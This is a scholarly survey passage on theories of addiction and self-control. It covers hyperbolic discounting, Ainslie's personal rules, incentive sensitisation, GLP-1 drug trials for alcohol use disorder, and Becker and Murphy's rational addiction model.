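How steeply people discount does vary with drug use. Heyman, in a commentary on Ainslie's article, cites studies in which heroin addicts discounted more steeply than people who did not use heroin, and Harvard students who smoked regularly discounted more steeply than those who smoked only at weekends or not at all. Steep discounting may make people more likely to become addicted, but drug use may also make discounting steeper. Ainslie mentions a study of smokers who quit, which found that they discounted less steeply after a year without cigarettes.

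In most of these studies, experimenters ask people on a single day about rewards at various delays. A hyperbolic pattern in the answers implies that people's preferences will reverse later, but the experimenters do not observe the reversal. In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), however, Read and van Leeuwen asked employees in Amsterdam to choose a snack for the following week, then let them choose again when the snack arrived. In the comparison that economists usually quote, 74 per cent chose a healthy snack in advance, but 70 per cent chose an unhealthy one when it was time to eat. People who expected to be hungry when the snack came were more likely to choose an unhealthy one even a week ahead.

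Two meta-analyses have pooled estimates of β. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2021), in *Quasi-hyperbolic Present Bias*, collected 81 estimates from 62 papers. The average was 0.82 for money and 0.66 for other rewards. They found signs that strong present bias is more likely to be published than weak, but after they corrected for this, the overall average was 0.87, which still indicates present bias. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) examined 220 estimates from 28 articles that all used the same method, in which participants divide money or tedious work between an earlier and a later date. They also found present bias on average. It was stronger for effort and other non-monetary outcomes than for money, but this difference shrank after a similar correction.

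A weaker bias for money makes sense, since someone who receives money today need not spend it today. The averages are fairly modest. With δ at 1, a person whose β is 0.82 would never take 50 now over 100 later, because the 100 would be worth 82 to her. She would take 50 now over 60 later, since the 60 would be worth only 49.2. Present bias of average strength therefore explains reversals between rewards of similar value. To explain why a smoker chooses a cigarette over something he values far more, we would need to assume a stronger bias or compare each cigarette with only the small harm it adds.

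### Difficulty, risk and appetite

Enke, Graeber and Oprea argue in *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2023) that people's choices might also look hyperbolic because delayed rewards are hard to value. In their experiments, people who chose inconsistently or felt unsure of their answers discounted more hyperbolically, and making the task harder strengthened the pattern. Almost the same pattern appeared in tasks that required similar calculations but involved no delay in payment, so impatience cannot explain it there.

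*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) proposes that people who find it hard to say what sum today would be as good as 100 after some delay tend to give answers too near the middle of the range. They would then undervalue payments due soon and overvalue payments due late, so value would seem to drop steeply at first and then level off. Adding the same delay to both payments should not remove this effect, although it should remove any reversal due to β. If people are instead given a sum today and asked what delay would make the 100 equally good, the distortion should run in the opposite direction.

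*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* does not treat all hyperbolic discounting as a distortion of this kind. A person might discount hyperbolically and also find the question difficult. Asking him for sums would then exaggerate his impatience, and asking him for delays would understate it. The difficulty of valuing delay probably explains some of the hyperbolic fits in experiments on money. It is less clear how it would explain the snack choices, since choosing between fruit and chocolate takes no arithmetic.

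Andre Hofmeyr suggested in another commentary on Ainslie's article that people may switch to the smaller, sooner reward because they dislike risk. Either reward could fall through while both are distant, but when the smaller one is about to arrive, it is nearly certain and the larger one is still in doubt. In his reply, Ainslie accused Hofmeyr of bringing hyperbolic discounting in "by the back door", and the objection has some force. If each day of delay carried the same chance that a reward would fall through, its expected value would shrink by the same proportion each day, as in exponential discounting, and nobody would switch. Hofmeyr's explanation works only if the risk falls sharply just before a reward arrives.

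Ross (2021), in *Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?*, similarly argues that animals that look impatient may be responding to possible danger. A bee may fill up at a poor patch of flowers because she can see that there is no wasp there, but cannot see whether there is one at the richer patch over the hill. Ainslie answers that animals discount hyperbolically in laboratory experiments where they repeatedly experience delays of a few seconds. Ross doubts that such experiments teach animals what experimenters want them to learn, since a mouse that keeps to the wall of its cage has not learned that the cage is free of predators.

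A third explanation for reversals is appetite. Studies have found that arousal makes people more impatient, even for unrelated rewards. For example, sexual arousal makes people more inclined to take a smaller sum of money sooner. Some theorists therefore divide the value of a reward into a "hot" part that fades quickly with delay and a "cool" part that fades slowly. Even if each part fades exponentially, the total can produce a reversal. Ainslie accepts that arousal matters but thinks it explains too few cases, since people procrastinate over tax forms without being aroused and make impulsive choices about money that is months away.

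In *Reply to commentaries to willpower with and without effort*, Ainslie reported that none of the 26 commentators appeared to dispute hyperbolic discounting, though some thought other models would predict the same behaviour. This understates the disagreement, since Ross questioned whether animals' choices reflect discounting for time at all. But Ross and Hofmeyr did not deny that preferences reverse. Ainslie's account of self-control depends on these reversals and on the discount curve being roughly hyperbolic.

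### Naive and sophisticated agents

*A triple test for behavioral economics models and public health policy* applies the β–δ formula to a smoker over three periods. He makes a plan in the first, smokes or refrains in the second, and suffers any damage to his health in the third. Suppose that smoking gives him pleasure worth 3 and does damage worth 4, that β is 0.5 and δ is 1, and that cigarettes are free. While he is planning, the pleasure and the damage are both in the future, so he values them at 1.5 and 2 and plans not to smoke. In the second period, the pleasure counts in full but the damage still counts for only half, so he weighs 3 against 2 and smokes.

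Economists distinguish *naive* agents from *sophisticated* ones. *The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (2017) defines a naive agent as unaware of his present bias and a sophisticated agent as fully or partly aware of it. The naive smoker expects to follow his plan, so he takes no precautions. The sophisticated smoker predicts that he will smoke, and may use a commitment device, such as giving his cigarettes to a neighbour. Economists have tested commitment devices in field experiments.

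However, knowing about one's bias does not always help. A smoker who is convinced that he will give in tomorrow and every day after may see little point in holding out tonight. To hold out, he needs some reason to think that doing so will affect what he does later.

### Today's choice as evidence

Ainslie thinks people find this reason in the fact that temptations recur. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* applies his account to a smoker who might pay to make sure she quits for good, but who also strongly wants the next cigarette. She will smoke it if she considers it by itself, but she may refuse it if she sees it as one of a series that she will either smoke or refuse as a whole.

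Suppose the hyperbolic discounter faces her choice between 50 and 100 every ten days, starting today. The table gives the present value of always taking the 50 and of always waiting for the 100.

| Number of linked choices | Always the 50 | Always the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| 3 | 76.7 | 67.6 |
| 4 | 83.8 | 78.7 |
| 5 | 89.4 | 87.8 |
| 6 | 93.9 | 95.5 |

If she considers today's choice alone, the 100 is worth 16.7 less to her than the 50. But all the later choices are at least ten days away, and from that distance she prefers the 100 each time. It is worth 3.3 more than the 50 on the next occasion, then 4.3, 4.0, 3.5 and 3.1 more. The first four gains add up to 15.1, and the fifth brings the total to 18.3, which is enough to outweigh the 16.7 she loses by waiting today.

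Linking choices makes no difference to an exponential discounter. Suppose rewards lose 60 per cent of their value to her with every ten days of delay, and she can have 50 now or 100 in ten days, which she values at 40. If she faces the same choice every ten days, she now values the next pair at 20 and 16, and the pair after that at 8 and 6.4. The smaller reward leads by the same ratio in every pair, and therefore in the total, however many choices she adds. Linking can help a β–δ discounter, because her preferences between the rewards can change as they get closer. With β at 0.4 and δ at 1, she prefers a single 50 now to 100 later, which she values at 40, but she values two linked 100s at 80 and two linked 50s at 70.

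This shows only that the hyperbolic discounter would choose the 100 if she had to make all six choices at once. But she does not have to, and she would prefer a plan to take the 50 today and the 100 on the five later occasions, which she values at 112.2. As Ainslie says, a plan that allows an exception now and good behaviour ever after will always win. She will reject it only if she doubts that she would carry it out.

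Ainslie's theory relies on that doubt. If she takes the 50 today, she has evidence that she will take it next time too, when the temptation will be just as strong and the excuse just as good. A *personal rule*, such as "I always wait for the larger one", makes today's choice a test case for the whole series. Ainslie calls the process *intertemporal bargaining*, because each choice affects whether she can expect to follow the rule later.

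The longer the series of linked choices, the less certain she has to be that one lapse would lead to more. Suppose she is sure that if she waits today she will always wait. With six linked choices, she should wait only if she thinks taking the 50 today is at least 91 per cent likely to lead her to take it every time. With ten, 59 per cent is enough.

Ainslie borrows a thought experiment from John Monterosso to isolate the role of this belief. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does tonight. She then has no reason to refuse tonight's cigarette. If the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke again after today, she again has no reason to refuse, since one more cigarette will do her almost no harm. Refusing is worth the effort only while her future is uncertain and tonight's choice bears on it.

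The angel's smoker might still object that a choice can be evidence about later choices without influencing them. If tonight's cigarette only revealed how weak-willed she already was, refusing it would hide the bad news without changing it. Ainslie needs the choice to affect later choices, and his account explains how it can. A lapse lowers her confidence that she will keep the rule, and she then has less to lose by breaking it again. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, base a similar effect on memory. People recall their past motives and feelings imperfectly, so they judge their willpower by what they did and treat a lapse as a precedent.

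Ainslie compares bargaining with future selves to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in any one round but all do better if all cooperate. Bratman objected that a person has no motive to retaliate against her own past self. Ainslie replied that she does not need one, because seeing that she gave in before makes her less inclined to hold out now, which has the same effect. He illustrated this with a game in which people in a room take turns choosing between a dollar for themselves and ten cents for everyone. Choosing the ten cents for everyone is worthwhile only for a player who expects enough later players to do the same.

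Ainslie classes Holton's refusal to reconsider as a sophisticated form of *suppression*, which means keeping one's attention off a temptation or avoiding revaluing it. He reserves *resolve* for seeing today's choice as a test case. A smoker with resolve can look straight at the cigarette and compare it with everything that depends on refusing it. Ainslie can therefore answer Bratman's bootstrapping worry more directly than Holton does. Making a rule gives the smoker a reason not to smoke, because smoking would now reduce his confidence that he will quit.

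### Exceptions, collapse and rigidity

How well a personal rule works depends on what the person counts as breaking it. A smoker can allow himself a cigarette on his birthday without losing faith in the rule, because birthdays are rare and he cannot bring them forward. The excuse that today is special is more dangerous, because he can find something special about most days. Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction*, describes people trying out such rationales to see whether they will believe them afterwards. Thomas Schelling, an economist who had given up smoking, noticed similar manoeuvres. A smoker who has promised to pay a fine if his family catches him smoking might arrange a trip out of town just to smoke unobserved.

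A rule can also collapse after one lapse. Clinicians call this the *abstinence violation effect*, and researchers have described it in drinkers, dieters and smokers. Many recovering alcoholics believe that the alcohol in a single drink sets off an irresistible craving. Ainslie cites a 1977 comparison of experiments in which people craved alcohol when they believed they had drunk it, whether or not their drink contained any. This counts against a purely chemical explanation, but it does not show that a broken rule caused the craving, since people who think they are drinking may simply expect to want more.

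After a failure, people may give up on part of their lives to protect their confidence in the rest. In Ainslie's example, a student tries to speak in class and loses her nerve. If she treats this as a sign of how she will cope with strangers in general, trying again becomes risky. She may decide that she is someone who can't talk in class, which protects her confidence elsewhere but means that she stops trying. A smoker who has often failed to quit may likewise settle for being a smoker. After enough failures, a person may no longer believe any promise she makes to herself, a condition Ainslie compares to bankruptcy. He thinks this is why Alcoholics Anonymous asks members to stay sober one day at a time, since a promise for one day requires little trust.

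Rules that survive can become too strict. Ainslie compares a person's accumulated precedents to those that make old bureaucracies rigid, and Bénabou and Tirole also conclude that people may adopt excessively rigid rules. If any exception might become a precedent, allowing none can seem safer, even when an exception would be harmless. For example, a runner may go out with a fever because she no longer trusts herself to distinguish a good reason for skipping a run from an excuse.

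### Do people bargain with themselves?

There is less evidence for bargaining than for reversals. Rats become more patient when they choose between whole series of rewards, as Ainslie's theory predicts. Two experiments with people, published in 2001 and 2010, compared single choices with linked ones. Participants chose the larger, later reward more often when experimenters pointed out that the current choice might predict their future ones. The effect was smaller than when the first choice committed them to the whole series, and Ainslie admits that the results were not dramatic.

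Ainslie and colleagues later judged both experiments too flawed to show that people link choices in this way. Their own experiment used real money and separated the effect of linking from the effects of commitment and of larger sums. They also measured attitudes to risk, to avoid mistaking caution for impatience, and allowed for differences in how participants discounted. They report strong support for the claim that people link choices when they can. Their experiment provides the best evidence of the three, but it involved modest sums in a laboratory, and the team included the theory's author. It also does not show that people outside the laboratory enforce their rules through fear of setting a precedent.

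Another experiment tested for that awareness more directly. Two hundred adults did long, boring tasks in two sessions a week apart. Beforehand, they said how much they intended to do, how much they expected to do, and how far they thought the first session would change their intentions and expectations for the second. They showed little sign of treating the first session as a guide to the second. Ainslie replies that nobody had asked them to control themselves, so they probably did not regard their stated intentions as resolutions.

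If rules work as Ainslie thinks, a rule someone fully trusts should take almost no effort to keep. He cites studies of Orthodox Jews who never smoke on the Sabbath and flight attendants who never smoke during flights. Both groups reported no urge to smoke at those times and strong urges at others. The Sabbath is the better example because the smokers maintain the rule themselves. In *Resolve is always effortful* (2021), Massin and Gauchot argue that these effortless cases are habits left over from earlier resolve, and that resolve itself always takes effort. Ainslie thinks the disagreement is partly about what to call a resolution that no longer meets any opposition.

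Other commentators asked how much willpower achieves. *Willpower is overrated* reports that people resisted temptation reasonably well in some studies of daily life, but in another they succeeded in fewer than half of their attempts. Bermúdez, in *Willpower needs tactical skill*, points out that people also have to notice when they need self-control, choose a suitable method and check whether it is working. A smoker might do well with a rule at home and distraction at a party, but he could not work out from the discounting formulas which to use.

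Heyman doubts that people give up drugs by bargaining over separate choices. Someone who uses drugs regularly has sober periods before and after each use, so the order of rewards matters less than how much of her life drugs take up. Heyman thinks people quit because of the kind of person they want to be. His example is the psychologist David Premack, who smoked two packs a day for about twenty years. One day Premack left his children in the rain while he drove off to buy cigarettes, saw them in his mirror, and realised that he was putting cigarettes ahead of them. He turned round, picked them up and stopped smoking.

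Ainslie also counts Premack's story as a favourite example. He agrees that seeing oneself as a certain kind of person can motivate change, but thinks people have to defend that self-image in individual choices, each of which is a test case. The story fits either account, because it explains why Premack stopped that day but not what he told himself the next time someone offered him a cigarette.

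## The view that addiction is a form of compulsion

Ainslie and Heyman disagree about how Premack gave up smoking, but both think he did it by deciding to. William James described an alcoholic who thought he had no such choice. The man supposedly said that if a keg of rum stood in one corner of a room and a cannon kept firing between him and it, he would still have to go and get the rum. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, find it unclear whether James was quoting a real person. But people with addictions often say that something has captured them and that it is very hard to escape. Those who think of addiction as compulsion take such statements seriously, and many attribute the feeling to changes that drugs cause in the brain.

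### What "disease" and "compulsive" mean

In the late 1990s Alan Leshner, then director of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, declared that addiction is a brain disease. Many people at the time blamed addiction solely on weak character and believed that medicine should not treat addicts. In *Addiction as a brain disease revised*, Heilig, MacKillop and colleagues (2021) defend an updated version of Leshner's view against criticism from other scientists.

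Heilig and colleagues take their definition of disease from Jellinek's 1960 book on alcoholism, which defines it as a cluster of harmful changes in the structure or function of the body, together with a decline in how well the person functions. Addiction can therefore be a disease even if people recover from it and no scan can detect it. Heilig and colleagues admit that many of the differences researchers have found in the brains of people with addictions also occur in other psychiatric disorders, but they reply that doctors don't diagnose epilepsy, migraine or schizophrenia from scans either. They also argue that the label is useful, because people whose addiction goes undiagnosed are much more likely to go untreated. This is a good reason to use the label, but it doesn't tell us whether someone could have refused a drink.

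Heyman's finding that dependence on illicit drugs typically ends within a few years is a harder problem for Heilig and colleagues. They suspect that surveys count many people who were never severely addicted. They cite a study that interviewed people with a lifetime history of alcohol dependence again after five years. In principle, everyone should still have been found to have that history. About 90 per cent of the women and 95 per cent of the men from treatment units were, but only about 30 and 65 per cent of those from the general community. Opioid addiction also lasts longer than Heyman's figure suggests. Among people who survived ten to thirty years of observation, fewer than 30 per cent were stably abstinent. Heilig and colleagues nevertheless accept that most people who meet current diagnostic criteria do not relapse indefinitely, and they no longer treat a chronic course as part of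 what makes addiction a disease.

Lewis (2017), in *Addiction and the Brain*, objects that the brain changes resemble those that occur whenever someone repeatedly pursues a strongly desired goal, as people do when they fall in love. *Beyond the brain circuit* likewise concludes that the changes are real but that a brain that has adapted to drugs can adapt again. Since Heilig and colleagues don't claim that the changes are permanent, much of this dispute is about whether "disease" is the right word for a harmful result of learning.

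"Compulsive" is also ambiguous. *Addiction and Moralization* quotes two definitions of addiction. One mentions compulsive drug taking "despite the desire to stop", and the other, from the National Institute on Drug Abuse, mentions compulsive use "despite harmful consequences". A smoker who knows and accepts the risks meets the second description but not the first. Heilig and colleagues use the word for inflexible behaviour that persists despite its harms, such as drinking with known cirrhosis. They contrast it with obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which someone may wash his hands until the skin breaks although he consciously wants to stop. They deny that "compulsive" means that a person cannot do otherwise, and accept that drug use responds to incentives. In their view, addiction makes bad choices more likely without removing the ability to make good ones.

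This is very different from Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who always succumbs. It also does not explain why the bad choices become more likely. Some theorists blame habit, and others blame the distress of withdrawal. But habits tend to take over when people are not paying attention, whereas addicts are most at risk when they are thinking hard about a drug. Withdrawal cannot be the whole explanation either, since people relapse months after it has ended.

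### "Wanting" without "liking"

Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed another explanation, incentive sensitisation, in 1993. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) sets it out as follows.

1. Addictive drugs increase the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger, in a set of brain pathways known as the mesolimbic system.
2. Dopamine there gives rewards and their cues *incentive salience*, so that they attract attention and the person is drawn towards them. It does not make the rewards more pleasant.
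3. In vulnerable people, repeated use with breaks in between *sensitises* this system, which then responds more strongly to the drug and to cues for it. The change can last for years after the person stops.
4. A cue, or even a vivid thought of the drug, can then set off a burst of desire out of proportion to any pleasure the drug gives.

Robinson and Berridge use "wanting", in quotation marks, to mean the pull of incentive salience. A person can "want" a drug in this sense unconsciously and without thinking it worth having.

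Like other neuroscientists, Robinson and Berridge once believed that dopamine produced pleasure, but Berridge's experiments on taste changed their minds. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so their faces give some indication of what they like. When experimenters destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains, the rats stopped eating and would have starved without a feeding tube. Yet they still licked their lips when someone put a sweet solution in their mouths. People with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, also give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes. Berridge and Robinson (1998) reviewed such evidence in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* and concluded that dopamine makes rewards attractive, but neither produces the pleasure of rewards nor teaches animals to predict them.

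According to the theory, people can become addicted to a drug without enjoying it less. Robinson and Berridge cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who developed an alcohol use disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. Similarly, a smoker may enjoy his evening cigarette as much as ever but want it far more than that enjoyment explains.

Craving comes and goes because cues and surroundings trigger the sensitised response. Robinson and Berridge use this to explain why flight attendants who smoke rarely crave cigarettes until a long flight is nearly over. On their account, the cabin signals that no cigarette is available. Ainslie attributes the lack of craving to a rule the smokers fully trust. Robinson and Berridge could extend their explanation to Orthodox Jewish smokers on the Sabbath, if years of not smoking on Saturdays have made the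 day a similar signal.

### Is craving a mistake about pleasure?

Socrates would say that the smoker simply overestimates how much he will enjoy the cigarette. Some neuroscientists hold a modern version of this view. Suppose an animal keeps a running average of how good a food has been. It can update the average with each new sample by this rule:

new average = old average + (value of new sample − old average) / number of samples, including the new one

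If four samples averaged 5 and the fifth is worth 10, the new average is 5 + (10 − 5)/5, or 6. The difference in brackets is a *prediction error*, and according to an influential theory, dopamine signals this error. If so, a drug that releases dopamine would register as better than expected, however good it actually was, and the user would come to expect too much pleasure from it.

Holton and Berridge accept that the brain might make this kind of calculation, but they think the result adjusts desires directly, without any belief about pleasure. These adjustments normally shrink as the food stops surprising the animal, but a drug that raises dopamine directly could keep strengthening the desire with every dose. The smoker might then want a cigarette just as much even when he knows exactly how little he will enjoy it.

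Cindy Wyvell's experiments with rats help decide between these explanations. She trained the rats to press a lever for sugar and, on other days, to associate a sound with free sugar. She then gave some of them amphetamine through a tube into the brain, which greatly increased dopamine release, and gave the others an inert substance. Both groups liked sugar equally, judging by their facial expressions, and pressed the lever about equally often when there was no sound. When the sound played, both groups pressed more, but the amphetamine group pressed more than four times as often as before and over 50 per cent more than the other group, even though no sugar was present. They slowed down again when the sound stopped. In a related experiment, rats that had received amphetamine, and then none for ten days, pressed twice as often when they heard the sound as rats that had never had the drug.

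Holton and Berridge find it hard to believe that the rats' opinion of sugar rose and fell with the sound. A defender of the learning theory might answer that the sound briefly made the rats expect sugar, and that amphetamine exaggerated the expectation. Another experiment makes this reply less convincing. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained rats with a metal lever that always came before a taste of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and the rats learned to find the lever repulsive. The experimenters then depleted the rats' bodies of sodium, which had never happened to these animals before. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it. They had not yet tasted salt in their new state, so they had no memory of enjoying intense saltiness that could have drawn them to the lever.

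*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the idea behind this result to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who proposed in the 1980s that how strongly a cue attracts an animal depends on the animal's current bodily state as well as on what it has learned. The experiment supports him, but it doesn't fully separate "wanting" from "liking". According to *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, sodium shortage makes rats both like and want salt more, so they would probably have enjoyed the water if they had got it. Salt may also be a special case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that no other food is known to switch between punishing and rewarding an animal according to its bodily needs. Even Holton and Berridge disagree about similar findings. Holton is inclined to think that the rats formed a latent desire for salt when they first tasted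 it, while Berridge thinks they only learned what the cue led to and formed the desire once they needed salt.

Robinson and Berridge describe a more extreme separation between wanting and liking in experiments on "wanting what hurts". Rats normally avoid an electrified rod after touching it once or twice. But when experimenters stimulated the amygdala, a region connected with the mesolimbic system, as the rats encountered the rod, the rats kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. The shocks remained unpleasant. This shows that a brain can make an animal strongly pursue something that gives only pain, but it took artificial stimulation. Robinson and Berridge suggest only that a few extreme human addictions might be similar.

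### Craving and valuation in people

Studies of people also show "wanting" without matching pleasure. In one, cocaine users could press two buttons, one for saline and the other for a dose of cocaine too weak for them to feel. They said both were worthless and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more often.

Medicines for Parkinson's disease provide stronger evidence that changes to the dopamine system can cause addictive behaviour. Robinson and Berridge report that unmedicated patients are less prone to addictions than other people. But up to 45 per cent of patients who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or binge eating. Some patients also take far more of a dopamine-boosting medicine than their doctors prescribe, although they do not necessarily like it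 more than other patients do.

Some researchers doubt that the incentive-sensitization theory explains opioid addiction, because they doubt that people need the mesolimbic dopamine system to become addicted to opioids. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, argue that the theory can include opioid addiction, but acknowledge that this is controversial. Evidence that people addicted to opioids have strong cravings doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't show which brain system produces the cravings.

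Craving also changes what people will give up for a drug. Badger and colleagues offered patients taking buprenorphine, an opioid used to treat opioid addiction, choices between an extra dose and cash. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, participants who were craving valued an immediate extra dose at a median of $75. Badger and colleagues concluded that addicts underestimate the effects of deprivation when they are not deprived. If so, a smoker who plans his evening after his morning cigarette will probably expect a weaker craving than he gets.

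Later research on people in treatment for opioid addiction found that craving raised what they would pay for items connected with their drug use, but not for other items they found equally desirable. The increase was greater when researchers offered larger quantities, which suggests that craving multiplies the value of these items. Craving therefore seems to work through the same processes people use to weigh other purchases. But the price someone will pay measures how strongly they want something at that moment, not whether they think it is worth having, so a craving can raise the price without changing their better judgment.

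### When a drug reduces craving

If craving makes people drink, reducing it should make them drink less. Semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity that imitates the gut hormone GLP-1, has given researchers a way to test this. Some people who took such drugs for other reasons reported drinking less. In a randomised trial, *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (2025), Hendershot and colleagues compared semaglutide with a placebo. *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface* reports that low doses reduced weekly craving, drinks per drinking day and the amount people drank in a laboratory test. Semaglutide had no significant effect on depression scores, so better mood probably does not explain the result.

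Semaglutide gave participants no new argument against drinking, so their weaker cravings fit the idea that the strength of a craving can change separately from a person's opinion of the drug. But this doesn't show that they drank less because they craved less. Semaglutide may have made alcohol less pleasant, or drinking less may have weakened the craving. Even if weaker cravings did reduce drinking, that wouldn't show that the cravings had been irresistible, because weakening a craving would help people who could have resisted it as well as people who could not.

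There is still little evidence from other trials. *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)* counts only three published randomised trials of such drugs in people with the disorder, one each for semaglutide, exenatide and dulaglutide. Dulaglutide reduced drinking compared with a placebo. Exenatide reduced the brain's response to alcohol cues, which is consistent with an account based on incentive salience, but it did not significantly reduce heavy drinking days across all patients. A reduction appeared only in an exploratory analysis of obese patients. Only 58 of the 127 patients completed the exenatide trial.

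A much larger study, *Associations of semaglutide with incidence and recurrence of alcohol use disorder*, examined the medical records of 83,825 patients with obesity. It found that those who took semaglutide had a 50 to 56 per cent lower risk of developing the disorder or relapsing into it over a year than those who took other weight-loss drugs. However, the patients were not randomly assigned to a drug, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. *GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists for Treating Alcohol Use Disorder* lists a completed trial of semaglutide tablets that measured craving, drinking and the brain's response to cues in the same people. That trial could help show whether the three change together.

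### Strong, but resistible?

The experiments support the claim that a drug's pull can be out of proportion to the pleasure it gives and can persist when a person thinks the drug is bad for him. They do not show that anyone is unable to resist this pull. Wyvell measured how often rats pressed a lever, and a rat that pressed four times as often may have had no reason to hold back.

Robinson and Berridge describe addiction as a *motivational compulsion*, which distorts a person's choices instead of overriding them. They do not claim that addicts are helpless in the way that someone carried off by a strong wind is. They compare addiction to a starving person's hunger, which makes food nearly irresistible. An addict may resist such an urge many times, but few people can resist it every time.

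Because cravings recur, a person who is very likely to resist each one may still probably relapse. If a smoker has a 99 per cent chance of resisting each craving, and no craving affects the next, his chance of resisting a hundred in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. This would count as compulsion if the word covers motives that a person cannot reliably resist, but not if it covers only motives that he cannot resist at all.

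Holton and Berridge take a position between the disease and choice accounts. They think we weigh most desires when deciding what to do. Someone who wants to visit St Petersburg compares the trip with others, and may lose interest if he decides that Moscow would be better. An addictive craving is more like an intention, since it leads directly to action unless the person stops it. Learning that the drug is harmful, or no longer pleasant, does not make the craving go away. But people can resist it, at least for a while. Holton and Berridge say that addicts would not walk in front of a firing cannon to get a drug, but would go round it or wait for a lull.

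They conclude that addictive desires are very difficult rather than impossible to resist, though they think it would be rash to rule out a truly irresistible one. On their account, an addict who takes a drug against his better judgment is often akratic. He may also be irrational because the system that forms his desires normally directs them at things that do him good, but the drug has made it create a desire for something regardless of any benefit.

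In this account, whether someone resists depends on his self-control as well as the strength of his craving. Holton and Berridge point out that self-control continues to develop into the mid-twenties, while dopamine levels fall from the teenage years on. Both changes may help explain why many people give up drugs around thirty, when families and careers also give them more reason to.

Holton and Berridge admit that they have barely begun to explain how self-control and craving interact. They recommend forming an intention in advance and not reconsidering it, which is also Holton's advice for ordinary temptation. This leaves Ferrero's objection unanswered. If a craving bypasses deliberation, refusing to deliberate will not stop it, and the smoker needs some other way to stop himself from reaching for a cigarette. Mindfulness may be one, since it trains people to notice an urge without acting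 on it. Holton and Berridge cite early research suggesting that such techniques make some difference.

They also think addicts' beliefs about addiction matter. A smoker who believes his craving is irresistible may stop trying to resist it, and will then smoke every time he craves a cigarette, even if he could have resisted.

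## The view that people with addictions choose to use

Some economists, psychologists and philosophers go further than Holton and Berridge and say that people with addictions choose to take drugs. They disagree about what kind of choice it is. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy think it is part of a consistent plan that takes account of the future. The psychologist Gene Heyman thinks that people choose drugs as they choose most things, by comparing the immediate options, and overlook the pattern their choices make. The philosopher Hanna Pickard thinks people have many reasons for using drugs, some of them desperate.

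### Becker and Murphy's rational addict

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, claim that people with addictions, even strong ones, usually look ahead and choose what best satisfies their stable preferences. In their model, a smoker's current satisfaction depends on how much he smokes, how much he consumes of everything else, and a *stock* that represents the lasting effects of his past smoking. Each cigarette adds to this stock, a fixed share of which wears off every year. A larger stock harms his health and earnings and makes any given number of cigarettes less satisfying, but it also makes one more cigarette worth more to him. Having smoked last year may therefore leave him worse off while increasing what he gains from smoking today.

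The smoker knows all this. He counts the *full price* of a cigarette, which is what he pays in the shop plus the value in money of the harm it will do him later. Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now would lead him to consume more of it later. In the simplest version of their model, this happens when

(σ + 2δ) × a > b

Here σ is the rate at which he discounts the future, and δ is the share of the stock that wears off each year. The term *a* measures how much a larger stock adds to the value of one more cigarette, and *b* measures how much more harm each addition to the stock does than the one before. Impatience makes the condition easier to meet, but a patient person can meet it too if *a* is large enough.

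A temporary change can also push a strong addiction in either direction. Suppose a quarter of the stock wears off each year. A man with a stock of 1,600 packs wants to smoke 400 packs a year, even after counting the future harm, and this exactly replaces what wears off. If a bad year raises his stock to 2,000, he would have to smoke 500 packs to keep it level but wants 520, so it keeps growing. If an illness instead cuts his stock to 1,200, he would have to smoke 300 packs to keep it level but wants only 280, so he gradually moves towards giving up.

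Becker and Murphy use such tipping points to explain why people tend to smoke a lot or not at all. They argue that temporary stress, such as fighting in a war, can push a rational person past the tipping point and leave them addicted after the stress ends. They also argue that rational people can end the strongest addictions only by quitting abruptly.

Critics complained that such a model implies addicts are happy. Becker and Murphy reply that people often become addicted because a divorce or a death has made them unhappy, and that they would be unhappier still without the drug. This answers the complaint but does not explain why a smoker would ask a neighbour to keep his cigarettes from him, since someone carrying out a consistent plan has no need to restrict his own later choices.

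### Do smokers respond to prices that have not yet risen?

The model makes the unusual prediction that a smoker who learns that cigarettes will cost more next year will start cutting down now. He expects to smoke less once the price rises, so a large stock of past smoking will then bring him the same harm but less enjoyment. A *myopic* smoker, who ignores the future, won't cut down until the price goes up.

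Early tests seemed to confirm the prediction. Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy compared cigarette sales in US states from 1955 to 1985 and found that sales were lower when prices rose the following year. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, tested the model on individual smokers and found that younger and less educated people took the future into account much less than others did.

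In 2001, Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, criticised the tests that relied on annual prices. Smokers could hardly have known about most increases a year ahead, since states enacted only 8 of 160 tax changes between 1973 and 1996 that early. Manufacturers and legislatures may also raise prices and taxes where smoking is already declining. When Gruber and Köszegi used taxes instead of prices and allowed each state its own trend, the effect changed sign. *An empirical analysis of milk addiction* shows that the standard method, when applied to aggregate data, also makes milk, eggs and oranges look rationally addictive.

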